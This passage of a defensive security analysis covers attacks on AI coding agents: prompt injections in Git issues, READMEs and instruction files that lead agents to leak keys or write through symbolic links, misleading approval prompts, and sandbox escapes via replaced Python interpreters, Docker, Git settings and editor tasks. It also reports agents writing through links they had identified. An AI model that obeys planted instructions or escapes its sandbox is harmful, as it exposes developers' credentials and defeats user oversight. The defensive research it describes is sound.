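A read outside the workspace discloses the file's contents to the model, so a private key may enter the conversation and be sent to the model's provider. To collect the key, an attacker also needs a way to send it out, such as a web request that the agent may make without asking the user. A write can lead directly to code execution if the target is a file that some program will run or take instructions from. Beber demonstrated this on macOS by writing a file that opened the Calculator the next time the user logged in.

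A read also requires a different repair than a write, because an attacker can use a disclosed key until its owner replaces it. If the key opens a server, the attacker may be able to run code there without writing anything to the developer's machine.

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, systematically tested file reads and writes by eight widely used coding agents. It does not name the agents because disclosure was still under way. The researchers tried absolute paths, relative paths and symbolic links with each agent's file tools, using targets inside and outside the workspace. The table gives the results for targets outside the workspace.

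| Agent | Read without approval | Wrote without approval | Mishandled links to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | No | No | Yes |
| A2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A3 | No | No | Yes |
| A4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A5 | No | No | Yes |
| A6 | No file tools | No file tools | No file tools |
| A7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A8 | No | No | No |

The first two result columns cover the agents' general policy on outside files. Lee and colleagues say that every agent except A8 mishandled links, but A6 read and wrote files only through terminal commands, so the result for file tools is based on seven agents. The problem is clearest in A1, A3 and A5, which generally did not allow outside reads or writes without approval, yet a link could still lead their tools out of the workspace.

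Because agent A2 freely read files outside the workspace, Lee and colleagues could steal an API key using a direct path rather than a symbolic link. They planted an instruction in a Git issue, and when the user asked A2 to fetch the issue, A2 read the key from ~/.bashrc. It then drew a diagram whose image address contained the key, and displaying the diagram sent the key to the attacker's server. Across all the weaknesses they found, the researchers executed commands through five agents and stole files from anywhere on the machine through four, in each case without the user's approval.

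The paper lists 15 issues that the researchers reported to vendors. Two concern A4's reads and writes outside the workspace, and none specifically concerns links. The list omits reports that vendors considered intended behaviour, including some where the user's own request starts the chain.

These tests date from 2025 and don't identify versions, so they can't show whether a current product is safe. Later work by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman suggests the problem lasted into 2026. They counted 43 file-system reports across 15 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and 13 sandbox escapes across five products. Those totals also cover protected settings files and path aliases, so they don't measure link flaws alone.

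### Why resolving the path once is not enough

Even a canonical path can lead to a different file by the time an agent opens it. Suppose an agent checks and approves /home/ana/app/logs/today.txt while logs is an ordinary directory. Another process then renames logs and puts a link to /home/ana/private in its place. When the agent opens the approved path, it gets /home/ana/private/today.txt. A sandboxed command running in the background can make both changes, because both are writes inside the workspace. Bishop and Dilger studied this check-to-use race, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman call it inherent in a design that verifies a path and then writes to it. Commey has measured how often such races succeed against agents' defences.

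Resolving the path a second time shortens the interval between checking the path and opening the file, but does not eliminate it. The program has to check the same lookup that opens the file.

The flag O_NOFOLLOW makes an open fail if the last component is a symbolic link. It would stop the write through config.json, but not the one through logs, because logs is in the middle of the path. A program can cover every component by opening them one at a time with openat, a call that looks up a name relative to a directory the program already holds open:

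```
root = open("/home/ana/app", O_DIRECTORY)
logs = openat(root, "logs", O_DIRECTORY | O_NOFOLLOW)
file = openat(logs, "today.txt", O_WRONLY | O_NOFOLLOW)
```

If an attacker replaces logs with a link before the second line runs, that line fails. A later replacement has no effect, because the descriptor stored in "logs" still refers to the original directory. The program must also refuse ".." as a component and do all later reads and writes through the final descriptor. This method rejects every link below the starting directory, including links within the same project that developers use for ordinary reasons.

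On Linux, a program can call openat2 to have the kernel walk the whole path. The call's flags let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths, according to CS50's copy of the manual. With the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call fails if any step leaves the starting directory. A relative link from one part of the project to another still works. The kernel refuses config.json and would refuse any other link that stores an absolute path, even one that leads back into the workspace. If another process is moving directories while the kernel handles a "..", the call may return an error that means the program should try again.

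According to a kernel header file, in a copy hosted by Google, the RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS flag blocks all symbolic links, and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT confines every jump to the starting directory. With RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the kernel would treat /home/ana/app as the root and look for config.json's target at /home/ana/app/home/ana/notes.txt, which does not exist.

These calls are less convenient than checking a string. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the standard C library has no wrapper for openat2, so programs must call the kernel directly. The call doesn't exist on macOS or Windows, though macOS has an option, O_NOFOLLOW_ANY, that rejects paths with a symbolic link in any component. Node.js's built-in file functions take a complete path and include no equivalent of openat, so an agent written in JavaScript needs native code to use these calls.

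RESOLVE_BENEATH also allows hard links, since the kernel never leaves the starting directory when it opens one. It applies only to files that the agent program opens itself. Agents often search a project by passing a path to a separate program such as ripgrep, which looks the path up again under its own rules for following links.

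## Approval prompts that name the link instead of its target

If an agent's path check misses a symbolic link, an approval prompt may still let the user stop the write, but only if it shows the file that will change. Many agents instead showed the path the model had requested, so the kernel wrote to a different file from the one the user had approved.

Suppose Ana's project contains a file named project_settings.json that is a symbolic link to /home/ana/.zshrc. The README says to add a line to this file containing a harmless command that prints "hello", and Ana tells the agent to follow the README. The model requests the edit, and the agent program's approval dialog shows the requested path, project_settings.json. Ana approves because changing a project's settings seems safe. The line goes into her shell startup file, though she thought she was approving a change she could discard with the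 project.

In this example the agent waited for an answer before editing, but its prompt described the edit wrongly. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, classifies this as CWE-451, the misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface. Following the link is a separate weakness, and the public records for two of the affected products list only that weakness. OSV (2026) files the Amazon Q flaw under CWE-61, and NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* files the Cursor flaw under CWE-59. A search for CWE-451 would therefore miss both records.

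### GhostApproval in six tools

Wiz tested Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf. Its test repository contained a symbolic link disguised as a settings file, along with a README with instructions for the agent to edit that file. In most demonstrations the link pointed to the file that lists which SSH keys may log in to the account, and in others to ~/.zshrc.

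| Tool | What the user saw | Wrote before consent | Fix or vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Yes | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 on 27 May 2026 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | A question that named the link | No | Rejected the report; later versions show a warning |
| Augment | No prompt | Yes | Acknowledged the report in February; no fix by 8 July |
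| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | No, by Wiz's account | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Antigravity | A permission dialog that named the link | No | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Yes | Acknowledged the report in June; no fix by 8 July |

Augment and Windsurf do not appear to have announced fixes since. Most Amazon Q users receive the fix automatically when they reload their editor. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists plugin versions before 2.20 for VS Code and before 4.3 for JetBrains editors as affected, and offers no workaround for them.

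Wiz's demonstrations show that each tool could write through the link, but not how often a model would follow such a README, because Wiz doesn't report how many attempts it made. The consequences also depend on the target. A new SSH key gives an attacker access only if they can connect to the machine over SSH, which isn't possible on many laptops, whereas a line added to ~/.zshrc runs when the user next opens a terminal.

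Augment also followed symbolic links when reading files, without asking for approval. Wiz made config.json a link to fake Amazon credentials outside the workspace, then asked Augment whether the project contained any keys. Augment showed the credentials in the chat and described them as part of the project.

### Writing first and offering an undo

Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the user could respond, so a more accurate prompt would not have prevented the change. Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons looked like a request for permission, but Reject could only reverse a completed write.

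Undo can be adequate for source code, because a wrong edit usually does nothing until someone runs the program. But a change to a list of SSH keys takes effect immediately, and a new line in a startup file runs if Ana opens a terminal before she clicks Reject. A user who steps away while the agent works may leave the change in place for hours.

The two defects need separate fixes. Claude Code and Antigravity waited for consent but named the wrong file. If an agent writes first and then offers an Undo button, naming the right file still doesn't let the user prevent the write.

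### What the model had identified

In several tests, the model identified the target before writing to it. Wiz found that Claude Code's reasoning described project_settings.json as a link to the Claude settings file, but the dialog read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q identified the link and wrote through it anyway. Augment noted in the chat that the file was really a zsh configuration file, then changed it without a prompt.

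Wiz attributes the same sentence about the zsh file to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of the attributions may be a mistake. The Amazon Q result and the other Claude Code quotation still support the general finding.

A model can find a link's target by reading the file's contents or listing the directory. But the agent program can build its approval dialog from the path in the tool call without using the model's reasoning. That would explain how the target could appear in the model's reasoning while the user saw only the link's misleading path.

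Asking the model to mention links would be a weak remedy, because the text that caused the edit can also influence what the model writes about it. The agent program can resolve the path itself, whether or not the model detects anything unusual.

### SymJack and approved shell commands

A user can also approve a misleading write as a shell command. *SymJack*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 26 May 2026, describes a repository whose instruction file led the agent to request an ordinary-looking file copy. The copy's destination was a link to the agent's own configuration. Once the user approved, the copy replaced that configuration with settings that started an attacker's MCP server the next time the agent launched. The server ran outside the sandbox with user-level access.

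Adversa AI made the copy with a shell command to avoid the checks for sensitive paths in the agents' file tools. It demonstrated the attack on six command-line agents, counting Google's two related products as one. The table gives the vendors' responses as of 27 May 2026.

| Tool | What the prompt revealed about the link | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing at first; partial warnings from version 2.1.129 | Closed the report as out of scope |
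| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Nothing in Gemini CLI | Declined it as a user attacking their own account |
| Cursor Agent CLI | Nothing | Closed it as a duplicate of another link report |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A warning only if the link left the project, without the resolved target | No reply yet |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Nothing | No reply yet |
| Codex CLI | Nothing | Closed it as a false positive |

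The Copilot result shows a limit of warnings about files outside the workspace. In most of these attacks, the configuration file was inside the project, so the write never crossed the workspace boundary. The write was dangerous because the agent would later act on the file's contents.

Adversa AI says that the revised Claude Code prompt shows the real destination, but its own comparison only partly supports this. For one project configuration file, version 2.1.129 warned that the file was sensitive but still named only the link. For a private SSH key, the main question gave no warning about the target, and the .ssh directory was named only in a second option, which offered to allow access to it permanently. A user who chose the plain "Yes" could easily overlook the directory name.

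On build servers, an attacker may not need to deceive a user. Adversa AI notes that these servers often trust the workspace automatically and run agents in modes that approve every tool call, because a job can't wait for someone to answer prompts. An attacker could put the instruction file and links in a pull request and wait for an agent to process it. Build servers often hold deployment keys and cloud credentials, so a successful attack could do more damage there than on a laptop.

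Adversa AI gives no test result for a build server. The attack works only if the agent starts again after the configuration changes. A workflow that starts the agent several times in the same checkout would meet that condition, but a job that runs it once and then discards the machine might not.

Improving the prompt doesn't help if the agent never displays one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's option to skip permission prompts also skips them for shell startup files and the agent's own settings. In Codex, a second model can review requests to cross the sandbox boundary, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this model has nothing to review if the approval policy is "never". The sandbox's limits still apply. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for an answer, which is safer for unattended work than approving everything.

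### Trusted directories and informed approval

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside Claude Code's threat model because the user had confirmed trust in the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. On this view, the agent respected both decisions, and the user was responsible for judging the repository. Google and OpenAI made a similar argument when they declined Adversa AI's reports.

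Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees project_settings.json can't make a decision about ~/.zshrc. Wiz presents this as an open design question.

Anthropic's position has some merit. Many ordinary projects contain symbolic links, and no agent can make a hostile repository safe to trust. A user who trusts such a repository may soon run its build scripts, which can change ~/.zshrc without a link or a misleading dialog unless a sandbox stops them.

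But a user's decision to trust a directory doesn't justify an inaccurate edit prompt. The agent still asks for approval of individual edits because the user may want to refuse some of them, including those that result from the model's mistakes. Even in a project with no malicious files, a developer needs to know when an edit will change a shared file elsewhere. Wiz has the better argument about the prompt, even if Anthropic is right that a user takes a risk by trusting a stranger's project.

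Anthropic's bug bounty rules also excluded links and aliases used to get past permission prompts. Adversa AI reads that exclusion as covering shortcuts that developers create on their own machines, not links that an attacker puts in a repository, but it accepts that Anthropic's reading is also defensible.

Other vendors' decisions don't show a settled standard. Wiz says that most vendors treated its finding as a vulnerability, but only three of the six had fixed it by publication. Google fixed the link problem in Antigravity and then declined the SymJack report. AWS went further than Anthropic in another case, CVE-2026-12957, which its bulletin also covers. Amazon Q ran commands from a project's configuration files, and AWS treated this as a vulnerability even though the user first had to trust the workspace.

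Wiz has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product that detects these attacks. It also belongs to Google (SecurityWeek, *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*), which makes one of the tested tools and competes with several of the other vendors. Adversa AI's separate tests make it less likely that Wiz's choice of products explains the pattern.

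Anthropic has improved what users see, regardless of what its bounty programme accepts. In April 2026 it made Claude Code show the full text of certain multi-line commands, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". Since October, one of Claude Code's permission screens has prevented users from approving a blocked call that they can't read in full.

### The dispute over Anthropic's dates

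Wiz reported its finding to Anthropic on 14 February 2026 and lists version 2.1.42, released the day before, as affected. Wiz found that versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the link warning in its edit dialog had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report.

The two accounts conflict, because 2.1.42 should already have contained the warning. The release notes for 2.1.32 don't mention a warning, but that is weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because Anthropic also lists no link change for 2.1.129, the release in which Adversa AI saw the prompts change.

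One possible explanation is that the February check triggered a prompt without explaining why. Version 2.1.49, released on 19 February, added a reason to path-safety prompts that had previously appeared "with no context". If so, a user of 2.1.42 could have seen the bare question that Wiz reported. Neither company has confirmed this, and it doesn't fully fit Anthropic's claim that the dialog already contained a warning.

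The SymJack result is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. Anthropic's statement concerned the dialog for its Edit and Write tools, while Adversa AI tested a shell command. Anthropic could have added a warning to the Edit and Write dialog in February and to the shell command prompt in May. It was still fixing related problems in between. The release after 2.1.68, which came out on 4 March, closed a gap that let Claude Code create files outside the working directory through a symlinked parent folder when the user had chosen to accept edits automatically.

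### One identifier for two Cursor reports

Wiz connects its Cursor finding with CVE-2026-50549, the identifier Ravia gives for the link flaw in DuneSlide, but their descriptions differ. Wiz says Cursor showed the user a proposed edit under the link's name and the user clicked Accept, whereas Ravia says Cursor failed to resolve the link and wrote without approval.

The CVE Program's official record, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), matches Ravia's account more closely, and its severity score is for an attack that needs no user interaction. It doesn't mention a misleading prompt or credit anyone with the discovery.

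The reports could still share a cause. If the SSH file in Wiz's test did not exist, Cursor would have failed to resolve that link too. Wiz doesn't say whether the file existed, so it is unclear whether the two findings are the same flaw.

Wiz's timeline puts Cursor's fix on 5 June, but Wiz also lists version 3.0 as the fixed release, which Ravia dates to 2 April. According to Ravia, 5 June was the date of the identifier. The record covers only the desktop editor, and Adversa AI's attack worked on a Cursor command-line version from 20 May, so updating the editor to 3.0 did not protect users of the command-line program.

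### What a sound prompt must do

The agent should resolve the path before it decides whether to ask for approval, and show the canonical path in the question. For Ana, the dialog could read, "Edit /home/ana/.zshrc? The project file project_settings.json is a link to this file, which is outside the workspace." Including the link's name helps her connect the question with her request. If the agent can't resolve the path, it should refuse the write or state that it can't identify the target, because falling back to the requested name recreates the Cursor flaw.

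Users need a warning that looks different from an ordinary edit prompt when a link's target is outside the workspace or is a sensitive file inside it, such as the configuration that SymJack changed. The warning belongs beside the main "Yes" button, where a user in a hurry will see it.

The agent must also leave the real file untouched until the user consents. It can still preview the change by preparing the edit in memory and displaying the difference. The approval must apply to the file the user saw, even if another process changes the link while the dialog is open.

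Shell commands are harder to describe accurately. An agent can read the destination from a simple copy or move command and resolve it, as Claude Code now does. Until 9 November 2026, Claude Code did not apply the same path checks if the model wrote /bin/cp instead of cp. Adversa AI recommends also resolving the destinations of output redirections and other commands that write files. A build script may choose which files to change while it runs, so a prompt cannot list them all beforehand. For such a command, the prompt should not imply that the command can change only the files named in its text.

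## What operating-system sandboxes block and what they leave open

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel checks each access when a process requests it. It can therefore block a write to ~/.zshrc even from a program that ran unexpectedly, whereas an approval prompt depends on knowing beforehand which files a command will change. But the kernel applies these checks only to the confined process. If that process writes a permitted file and a program outside the sandbox later runs it, the sandbox's limits don't apply.

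### How the kernel confines a command

On macOS, agents usually start commands through sandbox-exec, a program that attaches a set of rules (a profile) to a new process. Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, checks requests from that process and any programs it starts against the profile. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, explains that a profile can only remove rights and that the confined process still shares the kernel with the rest of the computer. Apple deprecated sandbox-exec years ago, but vendors still use it because it is the most accessible tool.

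A profile that starts with "allow default" permits everything that no later rule denies, so its author has to anticipate every dangerous feature of macOS. One that starts with "deny default" permits only what a later rule allows. This simplified profile lets a command run programs and read any file, but write only in one project:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
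(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/app"))
```

A real profile needs many more exceptions, and a missing one can make a program hang for no obvious reason. That is why some developers choose "allow default".

On Linux, vendors can combine several sandboxing mechanisms. Bubblewrap uses mounts to give a command its own view of the file system, so an agent can mount the whole disk read-only and then mount the workspace over it as writable. With Landlock, a process gives up rights to parts of the file system before it starts the command, and neither the process nor its children can regain them. Landlock rules only grant access, so a rule that makes the workspace writable covers every file in it, which makes it hard to keep a single settings file read-only.

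Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A filter can check a call's number and simple arguments but can't read a file path, so it can't distinguish a write to ~/.zshrc from a write to main.py. It works better for blocking whole features. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate.

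Suppose a confined command tries to append "echo hello" to ~/.zshrc. The kernel blocks the shell from opening the file for writing. Under Seatbelt, no rule allows the write, so the shell reports "Operation not permitted". Under bubblewrap, the file is on a read-only mount, so the shell reports "Read-only file system". The write also fails if it comes from a build tool that another program started, which NVIDIA gives as its main reason for enforcing limits in the operating system.

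These protections apply only if the sandbox starts. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though a setting can make it stop instead. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy also prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs until an administrator adds an exception.

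### What four agents confine

The table combines Anthropic's documentation with Plaskett's review from May 2026. The Gemini CLI row uses two sources. Kalendarov and colleagues examined Gemini CLI's container, and *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) covers the macOS profiles of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

| Agent | What the sandbox confines | Where confined processes can write | Protected configuration files | Off by default |
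|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (command line) | Shell commands and the programs they start | The working directory | Shell startup files; the project's Claude settings | The sandbox; limits on reading credential files |
| Codex CLI | Shell commands, except exempted ones | The workspace and temporary directories | Files outside those directories; Codex's own project settings | Network access; access to local sockets |
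| Cursor (desktop, macOS) | The agent's shell commands | The workspace and temporary directories | Files outside those directories; many editor, agent and Git settings in the project | Workspace Trust |
| Gemini CLI | The agent and its commands, in a container | The workspace and ~/.gemini | Host files that the container doesn't mount | The sandbox |

Cursor's list of protected project files shows how hard it is to decide which files are dangerous. Plaskett's copy covers everything in .vscode, JSON settings in .cursor and .claude, and Git's main configuration file and hooks. It exempts the .cursor folders for rules, commands, skills and agents. Developers may want the agent to edit the files in those folders, which often contain plain-text instructions. NVIDIA warns that files of this kind give an attacker a lasting way to shape an agent's behaviour. A prompt injection that added a rule there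 could influence later sessions without changing a shell startup file.

Gemini CLI's container left more exposed. Kalendarov and colleagues found that it mounted the user's ~/.gemini directory with write access on Linux and Windows. Gemini CLI loads settings from that directory every time it starts, in any project, and they can include hooks. On Linux, a command in the container could add a hook that would run on the host at the next launch, before any sandbox started. The directory also held the user's Google login token. Google had not released a fix when the researchers published their findings on 7 April 2026, 90 days after reporting them.

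By default, Claude Code also lets a sandboxed command read almost the whole computer, including private keys in ~/.ssh and cloud credentials in ~/.aws. Network access requires approval for each new domain, but a developer who approves a domain for one purpose may give hostile code a way to send those files out.

### How far a write ban protects the three routes

A ban on writes outside the workspace stops a confined command from adding a line to ~/.zshrc or planting a program in ~/.local/bin, even through a symbolic link. NVIDIA lists both locations in its guidance, with a malicious python or node in ~/.local/bin as an example. It also lists ~/.gitconfig and ~/.curlrc, where an attacker could change an address to send sensitive data to another server.

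NVIDIA considers this ban mandatory, along with limits on network access and a ban on changing agent configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace. It wants no approval option for configuration files, so developers would have to edit them by hand. This would stop many of the attacks on settings files described earlier, but developers could no longer ask the agent to set up its own hooks.

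The write ban covers only confined processes, so it didn't stop Claude Code's file tools from following a sandboxed command's link in CVE-2026-39861.

Users can also widen the writable area in Claude Code by adding directories that their tools need, which Anthropic recommends over running the whole tool outside the sandbox. That is good advice for a narrow path such as ~/.kube, which holds settings for the server-management tool Kubernetes. But adding ~/.local/bin so that an installer works would also let any hostile command replace programs there. When a rule lets the agent's file tools edit a path, Claude Code adds that path to the sandbox's writable list, so a developer who allows edits to ~/.zshrc for convenience also lets shell commands change it.

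Claude Code merges these lists from every settings file that applies, including the project's. Administrators can require the sandbox, but a developer can still add commands that run outside it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may also try to rerun it outside the sandbox. The retry goes through the normal permission rules, so an existing allow rule can approve it without a prompt. A strict mode disables these retries. Li found that in Codex, an allow rule can let a command run outside the sandbox on the first attempt.

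A sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace doesn't stop PATH poisoning inside the project. In Datadog's test, the wrapper was in the project's own bin directory, and Claude Code ran it during startup. A sandboxed agent could create such a wrapper without writing outside the workspace, but PATH would also have to include the wrapper's directory.

### Handoffs and the replaced Python interpreter

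A handoff is a file written inside the sandbox that a program outside it later runs or acts on. On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings that mostly follow this pattern, in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes three layers of a sandbox's boundary: direct execution, which is what the agent process can run; workspace writes, which are the files it can create or change; and host trust, which is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

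Handoffs exploit the third layer, and editors create many opportunities for them. An editor may run a project's Python interpreter, scan its Git repositories and start its build tasks without the agent requesting it. Users may also be unable to review a changed file before the editor uses it. For example, in Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands can change workspace files without a prompt, even when the same change through the agent's file tools would require approval.

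The clearest example involves a virtual environment, a directory that holds a project's own Python interpreter and packages. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which looks for these environments when a project opens. It runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version and location. The extension runs in the editor's extension host, which is outside the sandbox.

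The virtual environment was in the workspace, so the agent could write to it. In Lisichkin's test, the agent replaced the interpreter with a script that opened the Calculator, added a line to ~/.zshrc, and then started the real Python. When the extension next checked the Python version, it ran the script and still received a valid answer. The sandboxed agent could not have changed ~/.zshrc directly, but replacing one file in the workspace let it escape the sandbox and gain persistence.

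The script resembles the git wrapper from the section on PATH, but this attack didn't depend on a PATH search. The extension ran the interpreter from a known location, and the agent had overwritten the interpreter file there, so an absolute path gave no protection.

Opening the project, reloading the editor window or creating a new virtual environment triggered the check. The agent could create the environment itself, so an attacker didn't have to wait for a restart.

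Protecting directories named .venv would not have fixed the flaw, because the extension recognises an environment by its contents. Lisichkin repeated the test with directories called data_cache and build_output, and according to the logs, Cursor's extension host started the replacement interpreter. That is good evidence for how the escape worked, but the demonstration used a direct prompt, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with hidden instructions.

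NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in Cursor 3.1.2 and gives GitHub's severity score of 7.7. Lisichkin recommended either turning off automatic discovery or preventing the agent from writing the files that make up a virtual environment. Blocking those writes would interfere with ordinary work, because agents often create an environment to run a project's tests. Cohen and colleagues suggest running such helpers under the agent's own limits where possible. The extension could then still check the interpreter's version, but a replaced interpreter would gain no extra access.

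### The other six findings

The table summarises the rest of the series.

| Agent | How an action got outside the sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | An "allow default" profile left open a way to start programs through macOS | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent asked Docker Desktop to change files for it | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; the Gemini CLI team called it documented |
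| Cursor | The editor's Git extension ran a program named in a repository's settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on the safe list wrote settings that a later Git command obeyed | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran a hook from a Claude settings file in the workspace | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a project task when the user reopened the folder | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

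Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said the first would require social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites a Neowin report that Google patched neither. The article also says that three vendors had patched their products, which would have to include Google because the four products come from only three vendors.

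Google's reasoning is more convincing for the "allow default" profile, because that attack required Secure Mode, which is on by default, to be off and automatic execution to be set to "Always Proceed". *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the task attack worked even in Secure Mode, because Antigravity protected some files in the .vscode folder but not the one that defines tasks. The agent could write a task and the setting that lets tasks run automatically, and Antigravity then ran the task the next time the user opened the project. Users reopen projects routinely, so this requirement does little to reduce the risk.

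The Docker finding shows why a "deny default" profile may not be enough. Docker Desktop manages containers through a daemon, a background program with broad access to the user's files. A confined agent that could connect to the daemon could have it change a file outside the workspace, because the profile restricted only the agent's own actions.

The attack needed network access, which users had to turn on in Codex and Cursor. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but it did not treat the flaw as a default sandbox escape because, it said, Codex now blocks local sockets unless the user's settings allow them. The Pillar overview marks the issue as fixed in all three products, but Lisichkin describes a fix only in Cursor. Plaskett lists a Codex code change to block Docker Desktop escapes, so OpenAI seems to have strengthened its sandbox even though it declined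 to issue a CVE.

Codex's allowlist let it run "git show" without approval or a sandbox because the command normally only displays information. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that one of the command's options could write to the repository's settings file. When the user later ran "git diff", Git started a program named in that file. The first reviewers couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the instruction. Fogel replied that refusal varies from one attempt to the next, so a security control has to work even when the model complies. OpenAI accepted the report and confirmed a severity score of 8.6.

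Cursor supported Claude Code's settings format but did not apply its own protections to files in that format. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) had the agent write a hook that Cursor ran when the agent finished its turn. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, a malicious repository could also supply the hook. Plaskett's later copy of Cursor's protected files includes the Claude Code settings.

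### Three mistakes in defining the boundary

In CVE-2026-25725, which affected Claude Code on Linux, the sandbox failed to protect a settings file that didn't exist yet. Claude Code configured bubblewrap to mount the project's main settings file as read-only only if the file existed at start-up. If it was missing, as it is in most projects, a sandboxed command could create it in the writable .claude folder and add a hook. The hook ran with full user-level access the next time the developer started Claude Code.

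Kalendarov and colleagues reported the flaw on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it 16 days later. The researchers list version 2.1.2 as the first safe release. Until they could update, users could trigger the protection by creating an empty settings file before starting the sandbox. The researchers recommended protecting the path whether or not the file exists, or making the whole folder read-only.

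A Seatbelt profile can avoid this mistake because it can check every request against a pattern, including requests to create files. A pattern can still miss a file with an unexpected name. Cursor's profile blocked writes to .git/config, but Git lets users keep a repository's settings in a directory with another name. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, used that option to put the settings in a directory that the pattern didn't cover. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran the program named in its settings.

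CVE-2025-59532 was an error in how Codex chose the writable area. The model could request a working directory for a command, and Codex included that directory in the writable area. Fogel describes this as letting the model define its own security boundary. A prompt injection could make the model request the developer's home directory. The operating system would then correctly enforce the boundary Codex had given it, which would allow writes to ~/.zshrc.

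Ravia reported the same kind of error in Cursor in February 2026, months after the one in Codex became public. Plaskett found that flaws often recur across agents because their developers make similar design choices. A vendor can avoid this error by setting the writable area when the session starts and requiring the user's approval for any expansion.

Editor tasks have also caused repeated problems. CVE-2026-10591 concerns tasks in Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon, and Antigravity's task flaw is very similar. A task file looks like project data, but the editor can run it as a command. If a sandbox makes the workspace writable, it has to protect task files separately, or the editor has to ask before running a task that the agent created or changed.

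### Disposable containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can give an agent a separate home directory, so the agent can install programs and change startup files without touching the developer's. NVIDIA prefers virtual machines because containers, Seatbelt and bubblewrap all share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let hostile code out of any of them. NVIDIA considers gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program, a middle option. The attacks described here need no kernel flaw, so keeping the agent's files separate from the developer's matters more than giving the agent a separate kernel.

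Suppose Ana runs an agent in a virtual machine that contains only a copy of her project. A hostile command adds a line to the machine's ~/.zshrc, plants a program in its ~/.local/bin and starts a background process. Deleting the machine removes all three, including any that Ana would have missed in a manual clean-up.

Deletion doesn't reverse effects outside the machine. If the agent had an access token, hostile code could have sent it to an attacker or used it to publish a package. NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and supplying only those a task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. It also recommends creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding longer-lived ones on a schedule, such as once a week. With a weekly rebuild, planted code can run for up to a week and may gain access to the source code and credentials of later projects.

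Mounting the developer's real home directory with write access removes most of the container's protection. A command in the container can then add a line to the host's ~/.zshrc, and that line runs when the developer next opens a terminal. A read-only mount would prevent the change but still expose private keys. Giving the container access to the host's Docker daemon creates the same problem that Lisichkin found in the local sandboxes.

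Even without those mounts, harmful changes can reach the developer's computer, because developers usually want to keep the agent's work. If Ana copies the whole project folder back to her computer and opens it in an editor, she may bring back a hostile task, a changed Git setting or a replaced Python interpreter. With a shared workspace folder, these changes can reach her computer without copying, while the virtual machine is still running.

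Ana could leave some of these files behind by transferring only Git commits into a clean clone. Commits don't include the repository's own configuration file or hooks, and most projects exclude virtual environments from them. But commits can contain symbolic links, editor tasks, agent settings and build scripts, so she would need to review the commits before opening the project in an editor or running its tests.

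Ana could also run the editor inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole development environment, including its hooks and helper programs. The Python extension could then run a hostile interpreter without reaching her real home directory. The risk would return if she later ran the project's code on her own computer.

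## Why these attacks look like ordinary development work

Reviewing commits from a disposable machine or watching laptops for hostile changes only works if someone can tell a planted change from a normal one. This is hard because normal work makes the same kinds of change. Installers edit shell startup files, development tools reorder PATH, and package managers create symbolic links, all under the developer's account.

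### Legitimate changes that leave the same trace

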